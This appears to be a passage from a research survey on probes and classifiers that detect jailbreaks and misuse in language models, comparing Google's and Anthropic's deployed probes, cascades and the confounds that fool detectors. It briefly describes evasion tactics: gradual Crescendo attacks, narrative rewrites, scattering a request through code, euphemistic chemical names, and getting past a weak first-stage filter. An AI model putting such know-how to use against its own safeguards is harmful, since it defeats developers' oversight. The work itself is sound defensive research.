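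No published study appears to compare activation-based and text-based detectors on the same multi-turn attacks, with equal memory and training data. The benefit of using activations over text is therefore unmeasured, and we can't infer it from the high detection rates of trajectory probes.

### A comparison at equal memory

Equal memory is harder to arrange than it sounds. An activation at turn 6 already reflects turns 1 to 5, while DeepContext's embedding of turn 6 does not. Giving both the same recurrent network would still leave the activations with an extra source of history. A fair test needs a text encoder that reads the whole conversation so far, and it could compare four inputs:

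| Input at each turn | Reads the earlier turns |
|---|---|
| A. Text embedding of the latest message | No |
| B. Text embedding of the conversation so far | Yes |
| C. Activation of another chat model given the same conversation | Yes |
| D. Activation of the monitored model | Yes |

Researchers would train each version on the same labelled conversations, once with a linear classifier on the current input and once with the same recurrent network on top. The gap between B and D would measure what activations add to text. C matters because Kulkarni's models only read scripts that another model had written, so his probes were already a kind of text classifier. If C does as well as D, the benefit comes from having a large model read the conversation, which an outside company could do with an open model. Combining B and D would show whether activations still help alongside a good text tracker.

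Albrethsen and colleagues fine-tuned their encoder for the task, whereas a probe leaves the chat model unchanged, so the comparison should include both frozen and fine-tuned versions of B.

The monitored model would have to answer the attacks live, so that it has its own compliance point. The harmless conversations should match the attacks in subject, length and style. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) shows how much such matching matters for a related kind of attack. A probe trained on standard data flagged 95% of harmless look-alikes, compared with 11% after training with harmless examples that matched the attacks in position and formatting. At least one attack method should be left out of the training data, because earlier probes did worst on new methods.

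Each detector would then get a threshold that flags 1% of a separate set of harmless conversations. With 2,000 harmless test conversations, that means about 20 false alarms, give or take four or five by chance. The main result would be the share of attacks flagged before the first harmful reply, reported alongside the distribution of Yan and colleagues' detection lead. If B and D performed equally well, the reason to prefer probes would be their lower running cost, and operators without access to activations would lose little by using text.

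## Google's and Anthropic's probes in deployed models

Kramár and colleagues point out that running a second language model over every conversation could double the cost of serving a chat model if the two models are about equally capable. Google and Anthropic have both built probes for live traffic to reduce this cost. Google's probes screen for requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic's for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

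### Google's cyberattack probes

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard for a guardrail to identify because security professionals ask similar questions for legitimate reasons. For example, an attacker and a developer may both ask how someone could get past a login page.

The probes score only the input, meaning the conversation up to and including the latest user message. They take the activation of every token at a layer halfway through the model, then pool the results into one score for the whole input.

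Most of the training inputs are short, and only 41 of the 3,175 examples in the published breakdown are multi-turn. The test inputs differ from the training data by design. The multi-turn attacks are synthetic conversations that open with harmless or ambiguous security questions and end with explicitly malicious ones. Their harmless counterparts develop similarly but never become malicious. The long inputs surround a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens.

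The researchers set each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted average of its error rates on validation data. The weights are 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for the share of attacks missed, and 2 for the false positive rate on harmless security questions. The weights reflect how rare attacks are and how much ordinary users would mind being flagged.

### How a short request disappears in a long prompt

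The simplest of the probes is linear and averages over all n tokens:

s = (1/n) · (w·a_1 + … + w·a_n)

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a harmful request in a long prompt. If the request consists of ten tokens that each score 3, and every other token scores −1, the average is 1 in a 20-token prompt. In a million-token prompt, it is −0.99996, almost the same as without the request. Google's averaging probe caught 86% of short attacks but less than 1% of long ones.

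An attention probe learns which tokens to emphasize. A small neural network first converts each activation into a vector y. Each of several "heads" then computes a weighted average over the tokens, and the probe adds up the heads:

head score = Σ exp(q·y_j) · (v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j)

Here v determines how harmful a token looks and q determines how much weight it gets. In a long input, even a heavily weighted token can have only a small share of the total weight. If the key token has a weight of e⁸, or about 3,000, and every other token has a weight of 1, the key token has 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.3% in a million-token prompt.

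In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and flagged none of the harmless long inputs, although they write that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs. Training the same kind of probe on long inputs fixed the high miss rate but was 22 times as expensive, partly because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

### Scoring the most suspicious passage

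The researchers' alternative was to change the pooling and keep the short training data. In their MultiMax design, each head takes its highest token score instead of an average:

s = Σ max_j (v_h·y_j), summed over the heads h

Adding harmless text can't lower the maximum score across tokens, but each additional token is another chance of a false alarm, as Doda found even with short prompts. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

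Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests a probe that slides a ten-token window along the input, computes an attention-weighted average within each window, and uses the highest average as the score. A harmful request usually spans several tokens, so at least one window has a high average. A single odd token has less effect on the score because it is averaged with the nine ordinary tokens in its window.

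They also tested a linear probe with an exponential moving average, a running score like TrajGuard's in which the newest token has half the weight. The input's score is the highest value this average reaches. The table shows the results of four kinds of pooling for the invented request above and for a harmless input in which one stray token scores 6 and all others score −1. For simplicity, the tokens in each window have equal weights.

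| Pooling | Request in 20 tokens | Request in a million tokens | Harmless, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Highest token | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Highest moving average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0 | 3.0 | −0.3 |

With a threshold of 0, only the last method classifies all three inputs correctly. The moving average still reacts too strongly to the stray token because half of its value comes from one score.

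The researchers also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at one similar to MultiMax. All the new designs are non-linear because each applies a small neural network and then takes a maximum.

### Results on conversations, long inputs and rewritten attacks

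Each cell below gives the share of attacks caught, followed by the share of harmless inputs flagged. The last column contains only attacks.

| Classifier | Multi-turn | Long inputs | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 36.7% / 8.2% | 0.9% / 0.5% | 52.4% |
| Linear, moving average | 94.6% / 75.4% | 98.3% / 13.5% | 85.8% |
| Attention | 64.1% / 3.3% | 12.1% / 0% | 56.6% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 70.7% / 4.9% | 98.7% / 1.2% | 64.5% |
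| Attention in ten-token windows (selected) | 73.7% / 11.5% | 97.0% / 1.2% | 57.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 68.0% / 6.6% | 95.2% / 1.7% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 86.5% / 19.7% | 93.9% / 0.7% | 79.4% |

The new pooling methods solve most of the long-input problem. The selected probe caught 97% of long attacks without any long training examples. Its false positive rate was nearly the same as that of the attention probe trained on long examples.

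The selected probe caught 91% of short attacks but only 74% of multi-turn ones. It also flagged 11.5% of the harmless conversations. The percentages imply that this was seven of only 61 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. Kramár and colleagues state that their work does not fully address multi-turn conversations or jailbreaks.

More multi-turn training data might help, since 41 examples is very few, and so might a different threshold. The linear probe with a moving average caught 95% of multi-turn attacks but also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations. It may rank conversations badly, or its threshold may just be too low for them, since Kramár and colleagues describe setting the thresholds on short inputs. An AUROC for conversations would help distinguish these explanations, but they don't report one.

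The linear probes may also be weaker than they need to be. In a separate test on public datasets, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while a logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944. They attribute the gap to training settings chosen for much larger probes. If the same settings weakened the linear probes in the cyberattack tests, the advantage of non-linear designs is smaller than the table suggests.

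Crescendo attacks may be harder to detect than these synthetic attacks, which become explicitly malicious. Kramár and colleagues also scored complete inputs, so their tests don't show at which turn a probe would first have raised an alarm.

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the rewritten attacks by turning each harmful request into a narrative prompt, and an automatic judge checked that the model's reply was harmful. Kramár and colleagues call this adaptive red teaming (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but in the final version Gemini wrote each prompt in a single attempt, without feedback from the defense. An earlier version that used feedback was not significantly better. The selected probe missed 42% of these attacks but only 2.4% of attacks made with published jailbreak methods, so its resistance to familiar jailbreaks is a poor guide to its resistance to new wording.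 The researchers conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

Google has since deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say this work informed the deployment. The error rates above come from test sets, not live traffic.

### Why the probe comes first

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a probe catches 90% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 1,998 harmless conversations, so only about 4% of the flagged conversations are attacks. An operator that blocked every flagged conversation would block about 22 harmless ones for each attack.

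In a cascade, a conversation that the probe flags goes to a second classifier instead. Suppose this classifier confirms 95% of the attacks it receives and clears 95% of the false alarms. The table also shows a more sensitive probe, which catches 98% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless conversations.

| System | Attacks flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are attacks | Traffic sent to second stage |
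|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 1,998 | 4% | – |
| Probe and second stage | 86 | 100 | 46% | 2.1% |
| More sensitive probe and second stage | 93 | 500 | 16% | 10.1% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but can't catch attacks that the probe missed. A more sensitive probe catches some of them but requires more computation and raises more false alarms.

The calculation assumes that the second classifier clears 95% of the harmless conversations that the probe flags. The true figure may be lower, because these conversations are likely to be the difficult ones, such as the nurse's questions about overdoses. If the second classifier cleared only half of them, 999 false alarms would remain and about 8% of alarms would be attacks. A second stage is therefore most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first.

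Google's cascade accepts the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends only inputs with middling scores to a prompted Gemini model. A version that sent 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can outperform running Flash on every input, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

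### Anthropic's search for cheap monitors

Anthropic began working on probes because of a similar cost problem. Its 2025 guardrail used separate language models to check prompts and replies. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for cheaper ways to detect requests for help with biological weapons.

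Anthropic's researchers trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. One probe averaged the activations over all tokens. A second was trained the same way but scored the input with the moving average that Google later tested. For a third, they appended a question asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, then scored the activation at the end of that question. For comparison, they also trained separate language models as classifiers, which used between 0.6% and 25% as much compute as the main model.

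The second and third probes performed about equally well, between the classifiers that use 2% and 9% as much computation as the main model. The averaging probe did worse than the smallest classifier, because a little dangerous content in a long prompt has little effect on the average. The moving-average probe needs almost no extra computation, while the appended question adds an estimated 3% because the model has to process it.

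Cunningham and colleagues compared the classifiers by plotting detection against the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They did not use ordinary AUROC, which gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, including rates of 50% or more, at which no one would run a guardrail.

They also tested cascades and estimated the cost as

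cost = cost of first stage + f · cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless inputs that the first stage passes on. With a probe that costs 0.1% of the main model, a second stage that costs 25%, and f = 5%, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 1.35%. In their tests, the best cascades reduced the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

These results come from a fixed set of prompts. The people who wrote the attacks were trying to defeat other classifiers and did not know about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a cascade may create a new weakness, because if an attacker gets the weak first stage to classify a prompt as harmless, the strong stage never checks it.

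### Scoring the reply in its context

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a guardrail that scores replies as well as prompts. Anthropic's earlier system used separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply, and red-teamers found ways to exploit this. They could scatter a harmful question across a file of code and have the model reassemble it, so the prompt looked harmless. They could also have the model refer to chemicals as food flavorings, so the reply looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't received the prompt.

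The replacement is an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then scores the reply, as the model writes it, together with what came before. If this classifier is a separate language model, it receives the text of the conversation. A probe gets the same context through the activations of the reply tokens. At token t, the probe computes

p_t = σ(w·ψ_t + b)

where ψ_t joins the token's activations from every layer into one long vector. The probe is linear, unlike Google's new designs, but it uses all the layers instead of one. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, attacks got past this probe about 1.4% of the time, and probes on fewer layers did consistently worse.

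In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment, including the earlier turns made the probe rate harmful replies as safer, so context doesn't always improve a probe's score. The main results for Anthropic's system don't separate long conversations from single prompts, so they don't show whether its training prevents this error.

### Smoothing the scores and weighting the errors

During training, Anthropic's probe averages the score w·ψ + b over the last 16 tokens to reduce the effect of isolated high scores. The probe predicts harm only if this average, z, is high. In use, the software replaces the 16-token window with a moving average, so it stores only one number between tokens.

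The training labels create a different problem. Each label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. Ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring those sentences as harmless. Anthropic therefore weights the penalty at each token by how harmful the probe thinks the text is:

weight at t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose the averaged scores at three points in a reply are −4, −4 and 2. Their weights are then 0.002, 0.002 and 0.995. The table shows the total penalty with these weights and with equal weights.

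| Label of the exchange | Equal weights | Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.72 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 0.72 | 2.12 |

Anthropic's weights make high-scoring parts of an exchange count more toward the training penalty. Suppose the probe gives the opening low scores and a later part a high score. If the exchange is harmful, the penalty is small because the probe has found the harmful part. With equal weights, most of the penalty would come from the harmless opening, and training would raise the opening's scores. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm that would stop the reply, and Anthropic's weights make the penalty almost three times as large as equal weights would. On the recorded attacks, the weighting and the smoothing each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

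Weighting turns in the same way might make Kulkarni's detector less likely to flag ordinary questions, which it learned to do from conversation-level labels. The harmless early turns of an attack would then contribute little to the penalty.

### The production cascade

The final system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs the probe on every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

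z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

A moderately suspicious probe score of 2 and a reassuring classifier score of −4 give 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. Google's cascade can classify an input as harmful based on a very high probe score alone, whereas Anthropic's always runs the second classifier before doing so.

Combining the scores makes sense because the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate language models, and together they missed fewer attacks than either did alone. But the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did.

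*Constitutional Classifiers++* also describes cascades at OpenAI whose first stage is a light filter that recognises dangerous subjects. Such a filter sends both a chemistry teacher's questions and an attacker's to the second stage. Anthropic instead trains its first stage to recognise jailbreak attempts.

### Cost, refusals and red-teaming

The table compares the four systems Anthropic tested. Cost is relative to the earliest system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about CBRN weapons.

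| System | Cost | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. The cascade with a probe uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the cascade without a probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe escalated only about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier.

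Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the scores. The system would have refused about one in 110 escalated exchanges. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so it would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of queries. If errors were independent, up to 1% of 20-query conversations would contain a wrongful refusal.

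The probe saved computation, but it doesn't seem to have reduced refusals. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for its original 2025 system, which overstates the probe's benefit. The earliest system in the table refused only 0.073% of queries, and the two systems in between refused fewer than the final one.

The red-teaming results are encouraging but statistically weak. In 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, participants found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack answered all eight questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. At the rate found for the cascade without a probe, the same number of attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none almost half the time. The probe therefore doesn't appear to have weakened the system, but the difference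 is too small to show that it strengthened it. Experts outside the official competition also used automated tools to break the cascade that had no probe, so the competition results may understate what a determined attacker can do.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had upgraded its system for detecting and blocking harmful requests. Not every later model has the low refusal rate measured on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. So a refusal rate depends on what the developer decides to prohibit as well as on the classifier's accuracy.

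### Blocking now or reviewing later

Anthropic also checks conversations after each of the model's replies. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction to the end of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. Claude writes this assessment as text, so the system is not a probe. It still takes fairly little extra compute, because it reuses the model's stored computations for the conversation and Claude needs to write only a few more tokens.

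On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count attacks that both methods miss.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, self-assessment only flags conversations for investigation, and separate safeguards handle blocking. A 1% false positive rate is easier to accept for flagging, because reviewers can start with the most urgent flags and wrongly flagged users notice nothing. A real-time guardrail with the same rate would interrupt about 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless conversations.

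Later review also gives attackers less feedback. They can reword a blocked request until it gets through, but silent flagging doesn't show them which wording to change. By the time of the review, though, the harmful reply has already reached the user. Only a guardrail that acts before or during the reply, as Anthropic's probe does, can prevent that.

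## Tests on realistic harmless conversations: what the detectors respond to

Anthropic measured its probe's refusal rate on real traffic, but researchers have tested many of the other detectors mainly on harmless conversations written by a language model. Such conversations tend to be polished and stay on one subject, so a detector may separate them from attacks without recognising anything harmful. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, University of Louisville) compares one detector's results on synthetic and real conversations.

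### A gradient score over a sliding window

The detector, GradSafe, reads gradients instead of activations. A gradient lists how much the model's prediction error would change if each of its weights changed slightly. GradSafe adds the word "Sure" after the user's text and computes the gradient of the model's error in predicting that word, using only the weights that best separate unsafe prompts from safe ones. Its score is the cosine similarity between this gradient, g, and the average gradient for a set of known unsafe prompts:

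S = cos(g, g_unsafe)

Like many linear probes, GradSafe compares an internal measurement with a fixed direction learned from single prompts. But its gradient combines contributions from all the tokens, while a probe may use only one token's activations. The results therefore apply to activation probes only by analogy.

To use GradSafe on conversations, Sheta and colleagues slide a window over the user's messages, leaving out the model's replies. A window of size W ends at each message in turn, and the conversation gets the highest score of any window:

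S_conversation = max over t of S(messages t − W + 1 to t)

With W = 3, a conversation with five user messages has five windows: message 1, messages 1–2, 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5. With W = 1, GradSafe scores each message without history. The researchers also tried joining all the user's messages and scoring the combined text once.

The attacks were Scale AI's 537 human jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one set of harmless conversations, 183 in all, about subjects such as cooking and travel. Most were two turns long. The other set was the length-matched sample of 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

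### From synthetic conversations to real ones

With a three-message window on Llama 3.1 8B, GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.98 against the synthetic conversations and 0.76 against the real ones. The threshold that worked best on the synthetic data transferred even less well, flagging 8.7% of the synthetic harmless conversations but 90.9% of the real ones.

Part of the drop in AUROC may come from length. The synthetic conversations were much shorter than the attacks, and when a conversation's score is its highest message score, a longer conversation has more chances to score high. If a detector gave every message a random score, the highest score among five attack messages and two harmless ones would come from the attack 5/7 of the time, for an AUROC of 0.71. Length matching removes this advantage. But the advantage can't explain the whole drop, because AUROC also fell from 0.98 to 0.74 when GradSafe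 scored all the messages at once, without taking a maximum.

Some of the conversations counted as false alarms may also have been flagged correctly. Sheta and colleagues checked the WildChat sample by hand and found jailbreak templates and role-play tests of the model's safety, which they kept because real traffic contains them. Kulkarni's LMSYS data had a similar problem. His activation-based detector also flagged almost every real conversation when he trained it only on synthetic ones, so this failure is not limited to gradient-based detectors.

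The table shows AUROC against the real conversations for different windows, attacks and models.

| User messages scored together | Human jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | Human jailbreaks, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All at once | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Even the best setting is far from usable. At a threshold that flags 10% of real harmless conversations, single-message scoring on Llama caught 51% of the human jailbreaks, and scoring all messages at once caught 32%.

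The Crescendo column covers 149 successful automated attacks. Sheta and colleagues conclude that GradSafe scores the user's side of these attacks as more harmless than ordinary conversation because the attacker writes neutral, formal questions and the harmful material appears only in the model's replies. Length is another possible explanation here too, since the Crescendo attacks average 3.1 user messages, while 63% of the WildChat conversations have more than three. With random scores, a three-message attack would outscore a five-message harmless conversation only 3/8 of the time, giving an AUROC of 0.38. But this effect can't explain the AUROC of 0.32 for scoring everything at once, so their conclusion probably holds at least in part.

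### Whether more history helps

On Llama, larger windows gave worse results even in long conversations. Among those with at least seven user messages, AUROC was 0.86 for one-message and two-message windows and 0.74 for the whole history. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution. As a simplified example, suppose the unsafe direction is (1, 0), an unsafe message contributes (1, 0) to the gradient, and each harmless message contributes (0, 0.5). The unsafe message alone scores 1. Adding two harmless messages lowers the score to 0.71, and adding four lowers it to 0.45.

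On Qwen, the whole history worked best, which dilution doesn't explain, although no setting was much better than chance. The experiment also omits the replies and joins the user's messages into one text, so the detector doesn't receive the conversation as a chat model would. Husieva and Alvarez, who read activations after the full conversation, found that history generally helped and that compressing the conversation into one message hurt. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, history more than halved one detector's false positive rate but didn't help a second, which flagged every harmless conversation with or without it.

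So giving a detector more conversation history does not always help. A detector built for single prompts may get worse on longer text, while one that has learned to use earlier turns may improve.

Sheta and colleagues also tried subtracting a baseline computed from the context, similar to how NeuroFilter subtracts a starting value. AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67–0.72, depending on the version. They suggest that the subtraction removed some of the unsafe signal along with the harmless context.

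How much history a detector needs depends partly on how much the attack itself uses. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured this by replaying only the last k attacker messages in a new conversation, with the model writing new replies. They define the effective horizon at turn j as the smallest k that recovers the attack's original score, v_j, within a tolerance ε:

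H = min { k : score of the last k messages ≥ v_j − ε }

Dividing H by j gives the share of messages the attack still needs. For successful attacks of three or more turns, this share averaged about 0.5 to 0.6 across two automated attack methods. In the largest test of five-turn attacks, with 111 successes, it was 0.51, or between two and three messages.

For two-turn attacks, the averages were 0.73 and 0.68. Each of these attacks must have a share of either 0.5 or 1, so the averages imply that 54% and 64% of them worked again with the final message alone. In those cases, a detector that reads single messages covers all the text needed for the attack. In a typical five-turn attack, a single message isn't enough, but a window of three messages often would be.

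These measurements don't show that a detector can ignore the older turns. Wei and colleagues point out that the attacker may have needed the removed messages to discover the later ones, and a message that no longer helps the attack can still reveal the attack's purpose. Some attacks also depend on all the earlier turns, which the averages don't show.

### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same subject

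A detector that works on real conversations could still be responding to dangerous subjects rather than harmful requests. Schwarz (2026) tested this in *The Entanglement Wall* with pairs of similarly worded single prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, a request for help deploying malware without permission might be paired with a request for help analysing it during an authorised response to a security incident.

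Schwarz trained a probe for each of five models on 100 openly harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. For each entry of the activation, the probe takes the highest value at any token, which gives a pooled vector z. It then scores z along the difference between the two groups' averages:

v = (mean(z_harmful) − mean(z_harmless)) / length, s = v·z

Here "length" is the length of the difference vector, so v has length 1. The score is linear in z, although taking the maximum over tokens is not. Schwarz set each threshold to catch 95% of a separate set of harmful requests and kept it fixed for the main collection of 70 pairs.

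| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94% | 69% |

The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which Doda and the TrajGuard team also used. Those prompts only sound dangerous, whereas the legitimate requests in the pairs concern dangerous material. A low false positive rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence of how a detector treats security researchers or content moderators.

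The probes respond to more than the subject. When a harmful request was paired with a legitimate one on the same subject, they scored the harmful one higher 83% to 93% of the time. This doesn't provide a usable threshold, because scores also differ between subjects. Suppose a harmful request about fraud scores 5 and a legitimate one scores 4, while a harmful request about malware scores 9 and a legitimate one scores 8. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold that catches the fraud request also flags the legitimate malware request. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%.

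Schwarz calls the probes risk detectors rather than judges of context, and the evidence supports this for probes trained on broad data. Other classifiers trained on the same 200 requests tended to miss harmful requests instead of flagging legitimate ones. They caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests and flagged at most 21% of the legitimate ones.

Activations can still be used to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones, however, so the "wall" in the paper's title is not a fixed limit. For the three models tested this way, logistic regressions trained on the matched pairs had an AUROC of at least 0.986 on held-out pairs and at least 0.939 on two other collections of pairs. A second method also did well without training on the pairs. It used about 3,000 reference requests in 43 categories and took the spread of the activations into account. With thresholds set on separate reference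 requests, this method and a close variant caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main collection and flagged 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones.

A probe that does well after training on the pairs hasn't necessarily learned to judge context either. A classifier that used only word and word-pair frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.955 on the same held-out pairs, so the labels can still be predicted largely from the wording. An automated judge agreed with 94% of Schwarz's labels for individual requests but considered the wording comparable in only 72% of its assessments of pairs. Every pair consists of synthetic single prompts, so the study doesn't test whether stating a role or purpose earlier in a conversation would change the scores.

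### Detectors that ignore the rule

Whether a request is acceptable can depend on a rule, as in NeuroFilter's privacy tests. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) checked whether detectors use the rule at all. Their own detector is a linear probe on the last token's activation, trained on labelled pairs of texts, each containing a rule and a scenario that follows or breaks it.

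The probe had an average AUROC of 0.952 across 20 subject areas. The average was 0.955 both when the researchers removed the rule from every text and retrained the probe, and when they used a rule from the wrong subject area. With the rule alone, it fell to 0.563. The probe was evidently recognising scenarios that sound like violations.

If the same scenarios always break the rule, a detector can classify cases correctly from the scenario alone. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built 200 sets of four cases, each combining two rules with two scenarios so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts whether the rule is broken. One set concerns a bank's use of simplified checks on dormant accounts.

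| Account, with $2,500 in it | Limits: retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | Limits: retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | Violation | Compliant |
| Institutional | Compliant | Violation |

Detectors trained on other data had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.54. One of them was Latent Policy Guard, a language model designed to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. In another test, Latent Policy Guard correctly identified the governing rule more than 90% of the time, but it changed its verdict in only 7% of cases when the researchers replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct. Training a classifier directly on the sets of four raised AUROC to 0.67 at best.

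An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.51 when it had to answer in a single token. When it could reason step by step, it reached 0.85 and got all four cases right in about three quarters of a sample of 40 sets. This helps to explain the failure, because a probe on the prompt can't easily recover an answer that the model has not yet worked out. However, the sets mostly require comparing numbers with limits, and some judgements about harmful requests may be much easier for a model to make in one step.

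The audit concerns written regulations, not jailbreaks, but its test would suit a probe such as NeuroFilter. An operator could keep the conversation the same, change the rules on who may receive which records, and check whether the probe's score changes.

### Separating the explanations

Several properties tend to go together in jailbreak datasets, and any of them can produce a high score. Each calls for its own control.

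| Possible reason for a high score | Control |
|---|---|
| Dangerous subject | Add legitimate requests on the same subject |
| Particular words | Train a classifier on word frequencies alone |
| Conversation length | Match the number of turns and tokens, and test length on its own |
| Gradual change of subject | Add harmless conversations that develop in the same way |
| Writing style or formatting | Use the same writer and format for both groups, and test surface features on their own |
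| Harmful purpose | Change only the requested action or stated purpose |

Comparisons with classifiers that use only words or length give probes some support. On XSTest, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports an AUROC of 0.51 for prompt length, 0.73 for the best word-based classifier and 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes, which clearly used more than vocabulary. Length can be a far greater problem in conversations, as the path features in *PsychoPass* showed.

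SafeDream matches the first message, which controls for the opening subject but not for how the conversation develops. Hu and colleagues account for such changes by including synthetic harmless conversations that grow more complex, change subject and run long. A false positive rate for these conversations alone would be more informative than an average over all harmless traffic.

Style is harder to control because a language model often writes one group of conversations and people write the other. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) trains a logistic regression on 27 features that ignore the meaning of the text, such as sentence length, punctuation and line breaks. If the same kind of classifier can separate attacks from harmless conversations, a detector can succeed on that dataset through style alone. Tone also matters, since in the compliance audit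 a direction learned from the sentiment of film reviews had an average AUROC of 0.914, not far below the purpose-built probe's 0.952.

Two studies found that probes often flag harmless text that resembles an attack on the surface. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes on cleaned versions of four collections of malicious prompts, with the harmful content replaced but the surface patterns kept. Accuracy fell from more than 98% to between 8% and 37%. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* covers attacks hidden in the data an AI agent reads. It uses a "clean twin", which has the same data at the same position in the conversation but no attack. A standard probe flagged 80% of these twins. The researchers also added plain-text attacks to the training data so that a probe couldn't learn to treat the formatting itself as the attack.

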